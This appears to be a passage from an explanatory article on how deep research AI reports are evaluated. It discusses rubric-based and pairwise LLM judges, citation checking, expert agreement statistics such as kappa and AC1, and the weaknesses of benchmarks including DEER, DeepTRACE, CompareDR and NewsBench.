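Many citation checks skip sentences without a citation. *DEER* tries to check these too, and illustrates its method with a passage about solar panels. The first sentence says that some cells have exceeded 45% efficiency and cites a source. The second attributes the improvement to layering different materials and cites nothing. The software links the second sentence to the first and checks both against the same source. A third sentence says that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. The software finds no source for it anywhere in the report, labels it unverifiable and doesn't check it.

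The "claim factuality" score leaves out claims without sources, which is a large gap. Suppose a report makes 100 claims, of which 60 have sources that support them and 40 are factual claims without any source. The report scores 10 out of 10 for factuality, even if all 40 unsourced claims are false. Those claims lower only its "evidence coverage", to 6 out of 10, and 40 harmless summary sentences would lower it just as much. The factuality score also measures citation support rather than accuracy, because the software compares each claim with the cited source without checking whether the source is right.

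The software also often links uncited claims to the wrong earlier citations. For 131 uncited claims that it had classified correctly, about 71% of the citations it borrowed were correct.

To test the last step, two people labelled 100 claims by hand and found 82 supported and five unsupported. The version of the checker that the team chose for large-scale use was right 77.0% of the time, which is consistent with 67 correct answers on those 87 claims. Accepting every claim would have been right 94% of the time. At most five of the checker's 20 mistakes can have been on unsupported claims, so it rejected at least 15 supported ones. It was too strict, unlike the judge in the computer science study, which was too lenient on citation support.

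The checker did better, at 88.5%, on a set that included claims the team had deliberately negated or given wrong numbers. It costs $0.95 per thousand claims, whereas DeepFact-Eval costs $1.16 per claim. It is cheaper partly because it reads only the two passages of a source that seem most relevant to a claim, so it can easily miss the passage that supports the claim.

### Agreement with experts, with and without the guidance

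The team tested the judge on 45 reports by five deep research agents, three for each of 15 tasks. Two experts in the subject gave each report an overall score from 1 to 5, which took an average of an hour and a half per report. Five language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then scored the same reports under four sets of instructions. The results below are averages over the five models, using the first version's rubric:

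| Judge's instructions | Same preference as experts | Correlation with experts | Agreement among the five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge overall quality | 66% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Judge each named dimension | 80% | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Use the detailed rubric | 72% | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Use the rubric with expert guidance | 84% | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The first column compares two reports on the same task. The correlation is 1 if the judge's scores rise exactly in line with the experts', and 0 if they are unrelated. The last column shows Krippendorff's alpha.

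On its own, the detailed rubric made the judges agree less with the experts and with one another. The team attributes this to the broad judgment that every item still requires, so more items leave more room for interpretation. For example, judging whether the reasoning has gaps requires knowing the subject well enough to tell which steps are necessary, and the guidance supplies that knowledge.

The experiment doesn't show that the rubric is needed, because the team published no result for guidance combined with the dimensions alone. The team also reports, without figures, that the judges agreed with one another most when they used only the top rubric items. A short list of dimensions with good guidance might work as well as the rubric.

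Fifteen tasks with three reports each give only 45 pairs, so the difference between 72% and 84% is about five pairs, and between 80% and 84% about two. Each correlation comes from three reports on one task, and the team then averaged over tasks. The guidance probably helps, since every measure improved, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The two experts preferred the same report in 79% of pairs. The judges' agreement with the experts was higher, at 84%, but the team compared them with the average of both experts' scores, which is easier to match than one person's, so the result doesn't mean that the judges were better than an expert.

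### Where current systems score worst

The revised version gives these scores out of 10 for five deep research agents, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen team, plus the open-source WebThinker:

| Dimension | Lowest agent | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Request fulfilment | 4.22 | 4.79 |
| Analytical soundness | 4.74 | 5.56 |
| Structural coherence | 5.12 | 6.53 |
| Information sufficiency | 5.66 | 7.90 |
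| Information integrity | 5.90 | 6.97 |
| Format and style | 7.05 | 7.51 |
| Ethics | 7.05 | 7.52 |

The agents write tidy reports that don't fully answer the question, as the *DEER* abstract also concludes. The overall score makes this somewhat harder to see because it weights all seven dimensions equally. OpenAI's agent scored 6.50 overall, but only 4.79 for fulfilling the request and 5.33 for its analysis.

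Scope received one of the lowest detailed scores in *DEER*, at 3.8. Reports often did not make clear what they covered, what they left out and what they assumed. An item on whether a report sufficiently developed each major requirement averaged only 2.3. The strict rule about missing elements may partly explain that score.

The number of references also scored low, at 4.2, but this is weak evidence of poor research. The formula gives 10 points only to reports with at least 37 supported references, and a report that relied on ten excellent papers would get 3.

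Models that reasoned without searching the web did better on request fulfilment than deep research agents from the same family. Qwen scored 5.03 without search and 4.22 as an agent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.96 and 4.66, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 5.08 and 4.51. The team suspects that large amounts of retrieved text cause reports to stray from the question. The tasks may also contribute to the gap, since they began as exam questions that test knowledge and reasoning. A model without search would probably do much worse on a question about last month's events.

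These scores are useful for comparing agents on the same version of the benchmark, but not as absolute measures. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, for example, scored 7.73 overall in the first version and 6.42 in the revised one.

### Experts writing a rubric for each task

A fixed rubric makes results easy to compare, but a rubric written for one task can be more specific. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a separate rubric for each task, with more than 2,500 expert-written items in total, or about 26 per task. The rubrics separate mandatory items from optional ones, so a report can earn credit for useful material that isn't required.

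Perplexity's *DRACO* (2026) uses rubrics written by 26 experts. This puts expert knowledge directly into the marking scheme, whereas *DEER* adds it as notes to a general one. Outside experts are a useful safeguard because Perplexity sells a deep research agent, but the company still designed the test.

Task-specific rubrics require more expert time for each new question. They also make it harder to conclude that an agent is generally weak at a skill such as explaining its assumptions, because only some tasks may test for it.

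### Turning users' complaints into measures

In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues at Salesforce and Microsoft used experts to decide what to measure. Specialists in an earlier usability study had tried AI search tools and identified 16 common failures. The team turned these into eight measures that software can calculate.

The software splits an answer into statements and builds two grids. One records which sources each statement cites, and the other records which sources support each statement. In the team's example, four of the answer's seven citations point to a source that supports the statement, so its citation accuracy is 4/7. The answer cites four of the ten supporting links in the second grid, so its citation thoroughness is 4/10. Listing a source without ever citing it also counts against the answer, because a long source list can make an answer look better supported than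 it is.

Two measures, one-sidedness and overconfidence, apply only to debate questions. A language model labels each statement in an answer as for, against or neutral towards the view that the question implies. An answer is one-sided if it has no statements for that view or none against it. It is overconfident if it is one-sided and the model also rates the confidence of the answer's tone 5 out of 5.

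Software can apply these definitions to thousands of answers, but the definitions are crude. An answer can avoid both labels by including one token objection, and an honest answer will be called one-sided if nearly all the evidence supports one side. The overconfidence measure also misses most overstated conclusions in scientific reports, such as a claim that a small study proves a treatment works, because the question isn't a debate.

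In the team's test, 54.7% of the answers from GPT-5's deep research mode were one-sided, as were 63.1% of You.com's and 94.8% of Microsoft Copilot's. Deep research modes were less often overconfident than ordinary AI search. The listed sources did not support 97.5% of the statements from Perplexity's agent, although Venkit and colleagues put citation accuracy between 40% and 80% across systems. Both figures can hold for Perplexity only if at least 40% of its citations belonged to the 2.5% of statements that had support. That would be unusual, so the 97.5% figure warrants some caution.

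The team checked the automated labels against human labels on two samples of 100. The correlation was 0.72 for confidence and 0.62 for whether a source supported a statement. Professional annotators and computer science students supplied the human labels, so the specialists who influenced what the software measures didn't validate its results.

### Tuning and testing on the same reports

*DeepResearch-ReportEval* revised its judge's prompts until the judge's scores approached those that three experts had given to 120 reports. The remaining difference averaged 0.72 points on a quality scale from 0 to 4.

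That is not very close. If the experts' scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.9, a program that gave every report the average score would also be off by about 0.72. The difference would probably be larger on new reports, because the developers chose prompts that worked well on these.

Suppose developers try 20 prompts, each of which would match experts on 70% of verdicts in the long run. On any set of 120 reports, some prompts will do better than 70% by luck and others worse. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will match the experts about 78% of the time. The developers would report that figure, but the same prompt would fall back to 70% on new reports. To avoid this, they could choose the prompt on one set of reports and measure agreement on another. The second set should also contain new questions, since a prompt can be fitted to a topic as well as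 to a report.

Even without tuning, an automated judge can consistently score reports higher than people do. In one comparison, 11 doctoral students gave 30 reports an average score of 4.04, while the judge gave them an average of 4.48. These averages don't show whether the judge ranked the reports in the same order as the students. If it added 0.44 to every score, the order would be the same, but more reports could reach a given pass mark. If it added more to some agents' reports than to others', the order could change too.

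*DEER* acknowledges that language models can be biased, but says its judge's high correlation with experts suggests that the biases are "systematic and manageable". However, a judge that scores every report too high by the same amount can still correlate highly with experts, and its scores would mislead anyone who uses a 7 to decide that a report is good enough.

### Judging two reports together

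Two reports can satisfy the same checklist and still differ in value. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two reports on Japan's market for older consumers. One estimates total demand up to 2050 and tests how much the result depends on its assumptions. The other divides older people into groups and looks for business opportunities in each. A reader may find one more useful, but a separate score for each report won't show why.

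The benchmark has 40 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. Language models drafted criteria from the rubrics of three earlier benchmarks, and three people reviewed the drafts. The final set has 776 criteria for scoring a single report and 323 guidelines for comparing two. For most comparisons, the judge first receives a map of each report's arguments, linked to the passages where they appear. It compares every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, because models may favour the report they see first.

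The software then uses an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to convert the comparisons into scores. The basic model gives each report a strength, and the chance that people prefer report A to report B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. The extension also allows for ties and for strong or weak preferences.

To validate the method, a reviewer compared 80 pairs of reports without knowing which agents had written them. The judge, GPT-5.5, matched the reviewer's preference in 69 pairs (86.25%, kappa 0.746). It missed all seven ties and picked the wrong winner in four other pairs. When the team gave GPT-5.5 both full reports to judge without the elaborate procedure, it matched 67, a difference that could easily be chance.

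The reviewer was one member of the project team, so the 86.25% measures agreement with one person's taste. It doesn't show how well the judge would match specialists in the 40 subjects.

Agreement was lowest on evidence, at 58.75%. The judge matched the same number of overall preferences with or without the results of source checks. Source checks may still be useful, because the reviewer received only the question, the definitions and the two reports, and may have judged the evidence by how convincing it looked. If so, a judge that correctly identified a false citation could have agreed less with the reviewer.

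A second experiment tested whether the judge detects when a report gets better or worse. An AI system edited each of 40 reports in three ways, following plans that people had reviewed, to make it better, worse or equally good. People then confirmed the results. On the 119 edited reports that every method could score, the comparison method was right 64.7% of the time, compared with 41.2% when the same model used the same criteria to score each report separately.

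| Edited report | Comparison method correct | Separate scoring correct |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 32 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Worse | 19 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| Equally good | 26 of 39 | 29 of 39 |

The judge clearly did better with comparison, but it still missed more than half of the reports that had become worse. Most of the benefit was in readability, where accuracy rose from 24% to 84%. On evidence, the judge was right 8 times out of 18 with comparison and 9 times with separate scoring. The edits mostly left the facts unchanged, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the judge would notice a new factual error.

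These results have the same tuning problem as *DeepResearch-ReportEval*. Each method needs a threshold for how far a score must change before the report counts as better or worse, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the best threshold for each method using the same edited reports they tested it on. Since every method had this advantage, the comparison between the methods is more trustworthy than the 64.7% figure.

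The team also had an interest in the ranking. Most of its members work at Meituan or did the research with it, and Meituan makes LongCat-DeepResearch, one of the nine agents tested. LongCat came second with 82.62 points, just behind ChatGPT's agent with 83.08. In an earlier set of reports from seven agents, LongCat had scored only 68.77. Five of the other six agents have the same responsiveness score in both sets, which suggests that their reports hadn't changed, while LongCat's had. If Meituan improved its agent after seeing how it scored, the higher score would partly reflect tuning to the benchmark. The paper doesn't report such tuning, but an outside group should repeat the comparison on new questions.

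### What a rubric written in advance can't catch

An agent can invent something that no rubric writer thought of. The value iteration guidance lists a proof, a bound and a counterexample for the judge to look for, but its writer had no reason to mention a made-up experiment or a theorem credited to the wrong person. *DEER* addresses this by checking claims separately, which works only if the software can link the invented statement to a source.

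A rubric can also become outdated, as one of the model answers in the Vals legal test did. A large new trial could make medical guidance outdated too, and a judge told to give the guidance absolute priority would then favor the older conclusion.

Rubrics also give no credit for a relevant argument that the experts hadn't considered, because no coverage item lists it. *DEER* defends its lists on the grounds that experts wrote each task and its guidance together, so any adequate answer should contain the listed material. That is a fair reason to penalise a report for omitting the material, but a report that offers something better still gets no credit for it.

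Wu and colleagues try to address this by asking reviewers to keep the criteria open to different research approaches, and by having the judge look at the actual differences between two reports. The guidelines are still fixed beforehand, so a difference that none of them covers may not count. OpenRS, another method, instead generates criteria after reading both reports. It matched the human reviewer on 63 of the 80 pairs, compared with 69 for the fixed guidelines, though the gap could be due to chance.

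Experts can find some of the missing criteria by reading reports before they see any list of criteria, as the scientists in the NASA study did with short answers. A benchmark team could do the same with a few reports from each new agent and add the faults it missed to its rubric.

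## How far experts agree with one another

Anyone who relies on expert judgment assumes that another expert would reach much the same verdict. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on a small scale in *The Alien Space of Science*. They built a method for finding unusual research ideas about language models. To compare it with other methods, they gave the ideas to a chain of AI agents that searched the literature, ran experiments and wrote reports. The reports contain new experiments, so they aren't ordinary deep research reports.

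The team recruited 50 people online, all with a graduate degree and a background in computer science or AI, and paid them to compare two reports each. Five people judged each of ten pairs without knowing which method had supplied the ideas. Two people judging the same pair preferred the same report 58% of the time. GPT-5.5, used as an automated judge, picked the same report as an individual expert 68% of the time and the same report as the majority on eight of the ten pairs.

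Tiptree, a research-tool company co-founded by two of the authors, funded the work. Most of the authors' evidence that the method produces good ideas comes from automated judges, so they had a stake in showing that such a judge agrees with experts.

### Why the judge agreed with experts more than they agreed with each other

A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with one another. Suppose that for every pair of reports, 70% of experts prefer one and 30% prefer the other. Two experts chosen at random agree 58% of the time, because both are in the majority 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both are in the minority 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). A judge that always picks the more popular report agrees with a random expert 70% of the time. Its agreement is higher because it never picks the report that the minority prefers.

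GPT-5.5's 68% is therefore about what a judge could achieve by predicting well which report most experts would prefer, which doesn't require more knowledge than the experts have. If most of them preferred longer or tidier reports, a judge that favored the same features would score well even with little grasp of the content.

Ten pairs are also too few to show much. If the experts could not declare a tie, the published totals fit only two patterns of votes. Either the experts were unanimous on three pairs and split three to two on the other seven, or they were unanimous on one, split four to one on six and split three to two on three. In both cases, a single changed vote would have reversed the majority on each of at least three pairs.

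The 95% confidence interval for the judge's 68% runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' own 58%, so its lead could be luck. Even the experts' agreement is close to chance. If all 50 experts had chosen at random, they would have agreed at least 58% of the time in about one experiment in eleven. A judge choosing at random would match eight or more of the ten majorities about 5% of the time. Having more people read the same ten pairs would make each majority more reliable, but finding out how the judge does on other reports would require more pairs.

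Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected far more comparisons for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. The team, from Tencent and two Chinese universities, had 16 people with at least a master's degree compare more than 5,000 pairs of deep research reports, with at least three people judging each pair. Two people judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.428. The same calculation gives only about 0.16 for the ten-pair test, assuming both reports in a pair were equally likely to win by chance.

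Lv and colleagues had discarded reports with obvious errors and kept the two best for each question, which should have made the choice harder. Agreement was still higher than in the ten-pair test, and highest on legal questions. In *DEER*, two experts agreed on 79% of pairs. The computer science experts who validated ScholarQA-CS2 agreed on only 55%, but they could also call a tie, which gave them more ways to disagree. How often experts agree depends on how much the reports differ, what the graders know and which answers they can give.

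### Correct criticisms and important ones

How far experts agree also depends on the question. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from peer reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Humans wrote some of the reviews, and AI agents running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the others. The reviews were not deep research reports, but the task resembles claim-by-claim checking because the scientists judged one criticism at a time.

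The scientists worked on papers in their own subfields, and about half of them were faculty members. They first decided whether a criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated it as significant, marginally significant or not significant. If it was at least marginally significant, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. For 27 papers, a second scientist independently rated the same criticisms:

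| Question | Criticisms rated twice | Same answer | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clearly stated? (yes or no) | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant? (three levels) | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Enough evidence? (yes or no) | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The scientists agreed much more often about whether a criticism was correct than about how much it mattered. For example, one human reviewer wanted a chemistry paper to compare its method with an established simulation technique, or at least mention the technique. Two chemists could agree that the comparison was missing and still disagree about whether the paper needed it.

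Some of the gap comes from the number of possible answers. Two people who guess evenly among the answers agree half the time when there are two answers, but only a third of the time when there are three. Kappa is meant to correct for this, and it is slightly higher for significance than for correctness. AC1, which also corrects for chance, is far higher for correctness. The two measures give different results because they estimate chance agreement differently.

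### The kappa paradox

The difference is clearest for the 568 criticisms by human reviewers. Two scientists gave the same verdict on correctness for 84.7% of them, but kappa was only 0.12. This happens because nearly all the criticisms were correct. If each scientist marked 90.4% of them correct, then by chance both would say "correct" 81.7% of the time and "not correct" 0.9% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore about 0.826, and

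kappa = (0.847 − 0.826) / (1 − 0.826) = 0.12

Graders can agree on most items and still have a low kappa when one answer is much more common than the other. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. For a yes-or-no question, the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "yes" answers. For Q possible answers, according to *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, it is the sum of π(1 − π) over all the answers, divided by Q − 1. For the human reviews, this gives 2 × 0.904 × 0.096 = 0.174, and

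AC1 = (0.847 − 0.174) / (1 − 0.174) = 0.81

Kappa's estimate of chance agreement is therefore high when answers are one-sided, while AC1's is low. When two graders say "yes" at the same rate, the two estimates add up to 1, as they do here (0.826 + 0.174). According to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, Gwet objects to kappa because its estimate can be anywhere from 0 to 1, although chance agreement shouldn't exceed 0.5. AC1's estimate never exceeds 0.5 on a yes-or-no question.

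Kim and colleagues prefer AC1 and call values above 0.8 "almost perfect". That label comes from a scale for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying it to AC1, because values of the two measures aren't comparable.

The low kappa reflects how rarely the two scientists agreed on which criticisms were wrong, even though they agreed that most were correct. The published figures imply that both scientists called about 470 of the 568 human criticisms correct and about 11 incorrect, and that they disagreed on the other 87. When one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about one time in five.

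For the 340 AI criticisms, the same calculation shows that when one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed slightly more than half the time. Kappa was much higher for these (0.47 against 0.12), while AC1 hardly changed (0.84 against 0.81). One possible reason, which the study didn't test, is that the AI reviewers had to quote evidence for each criticism, which gave both scientists the same passages to check.

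In an audit, the disputed errors matter more than the many sound claims that everyone accepts. Researchers could avoid much of the argument about agreement coefficients by publishing the four counts used to calculate them: how many items both graders accepted, how many both rejected, and how many each rejected alone.

A high percentage of agreement can be misleading when the measure makes agreement likely by chance. In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (2026), specialists at a South African university answered questions about 24 papers on a virus and breast cancer, with three specialists per paper. At least two of the three gave the same answer to 92% of the multiple-choice questions. On a yes-or-no question, at least two of three people always agree, and with three possible answers, guessing alone would produce a matching pair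 78% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34 for the same answers.

### Fact-checkers and the word "most"

In *NewsBench*, a test of AI news reporting, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked experts why they disagreed. The researchers' organisation, Forum AI, builds tests of AI systems. In this one, the systems answered questions about politics and current events. Their answers were much shorter than deep research reports, averaging 11 to 19 checkable claims each in a test of four models from spring 2026.

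At least two specialists with fact-checking experience independently checked each of about 300 claims. They searched for evidence themselves and knew the date of the answer, so they could judge a claim by what was known then. Their instructions were to mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and true otherwise, even if the claim was ambiguous.

Krippendorff's alpha for these verdicts was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.51). The team had chosen the claims so that about 20% were unsupported. If each expert marked 20% of them false, chance disagreement would be 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement, so at 0.39 the experts would have disagreed on about 20% of the claims (0.61 × 0.32).

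From the experts' recorded reasoning, the team found that most disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard, not about the facts. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts could read the same speeches and differ over whether they justified "most", or whether a call for reform amounts to saying the council lacks legitimacy. The rule for ambiguous claims doesn't settle this, because the experts first have to decide whether the claim is ambiguous or clearly wrong.

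When the specialists disagreed, a senior expert, such as an experienced journalist or intelligence analyst, decided the final label. The team also asked the senior experts about ambiguous claims. This gives every claim one label for testing an automated judge, but the label on a borderline claim reflects one person's idea of how strict to be.

Experts agreed much better on whether an answer was politically neutral (alpha 0.72), which sounds like a more subjective question. To judge neutrality, they followed a flowchart with named rules for different kinds of prompts. The comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that detailed rules can matter more for agreement than how factual the question sounds. High agreement doesn't show that the rules are right, though. Wilde and colleagues accept that reasonable people could draw the lines elsewhere, and outsiders can't examine the full flowcharts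 because they are proprietary.

### Four reasons for disagreement and what to do about each

A single agreement figure doesn't show why experts disagreed. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), an overview of agreement measures, lists vague instructions, too little training and the subjectivity of the task as possible causes of a low score. For audits of research reports, separating four causes is more useful because each needs a different remedy. Telling them apart requires graders to record the evidence they used and the reason for each verdict, as the *NewsBench* experts did.

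Experts may disagree because they found different evidence, which is likely whenever they search for themselves. Two researchers reviewed the same topic for the UK government with the same brief, but only four of the 38 studies they cited appeared in both reviews. Two fact-checkers could likewise find different papers and reach opposite verdicts, each reasonable given what that person had read.

The remedy is for graders to share their evidence. Each grader can judge a claim alone, then read the other's sources and judge it again. If the disagreement disappears, it arose because they had read different evidence. Exchanging only the sources at first is safer, because a grader who also sees the other's verdict may defer to it. Giving everyone the same sources from the start is quicker, but then nobody is likely to notice a study missing from those sources.

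Experts who have read the same evidence may still set different thresholds for "supported". In the peer review study, scientists had to choose "not correct" if they had "any slight doubt" that a criticism's main point was both correct and clearly stated. One scientist could therefore reject a correct but badly worded criticism that a more generous colleague would accept. Kim and colleagues held no training session for the scientists to compare their standards beforehand.

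Clearer definitions help experts agree. For the "most states" claim, a definition could require evidence that more than half of the UN's members have said so, and specify what counts as saying it. *NewsBench* provides some evidence that this helps. When experts classified the sources that AI answers cited, for example as scholarly or journalistic, alpha rose from 0.74 to 0.82 after the team refined its guidelines. Experts who hadn't helped develop the guidelines then reached 0.83 on new sources.

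The improvement doesn't always carry over so well to new experts and sources. On whether a state controlled a news outlet, alpha was 0.93 on the sources the team had used to develop its guidelines, but 0.69 when new experts judged new sources. A team that rewrites its definitions should therefore test them with graders and items not involved in the rewriting.

Clearer definitions are less useful when experts disagree about what matters. One economist may want a report to explain the mechanism behind a result, while another may care more whether the result holds in other countries. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), which validated ScholarQA-CS2, specialists often called their differences with the automated judge subjective. A stricter rubric could make everyone give the same mark, but it would do so by putting one expert's priorities above another's.

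When experts disagree in this way, researchers should report the spread of opinions. *DRBench Pro* used the average of three experts' marks, each from 1 to 10, as its human standard. A report marked 7, 7 and 7 has the same average as one marked 4, 7 and 10, even though the experts disagreed about the second. An automated judge that gave both reports a 7 would match the human standard exactly but hide that disagreement. Publishing each expert's mark with a short reason would let readers see which expert's priorities are closest to their own.

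Experts sometimes disagree because one of them has made a mistake, such as misreading a table, missing a footnote or confusing two studies. Using hidden test claims, Huang and colleagues found that specialists often make such mistakes, even in their own fields. These disagreements have a right answer, so it makes sense for a third expert to settle them.

An adjudicator should look at the reasoning as well as the votes. In *ReportLogic* (2026), which compares the logical quality of deep research reports, three people first judged each pair of reports independently. An adjudicator with relevant expertise then re-examined both reports, the rubric and the annotators' explanations. A majority vote would take less work, but it would overrule an annotator who was alone in noticing an important detail.

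Errors that no expert flags still get through, as in the DeepFact audits. Suppose two experts each independently overlook 40% of the false claims in a report. Both will catch 36% of the false claims, and they will disagree about 48%, which go to the adjudicator. Both will miss the remaining 16%, which will pass as correct. In practice this share is probably larger, because experts tend to overlook the same subtle errors.

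An automated checker can find some of the errors that experts miss. In *NewsBench*, a senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the experts had marked true and the automated judge had marked false. In 60% of them, the judge was either right or had found a real ambiguity. One answer included the claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Measuring how often the judge and all the experts miss the same error requires hidden test claims.
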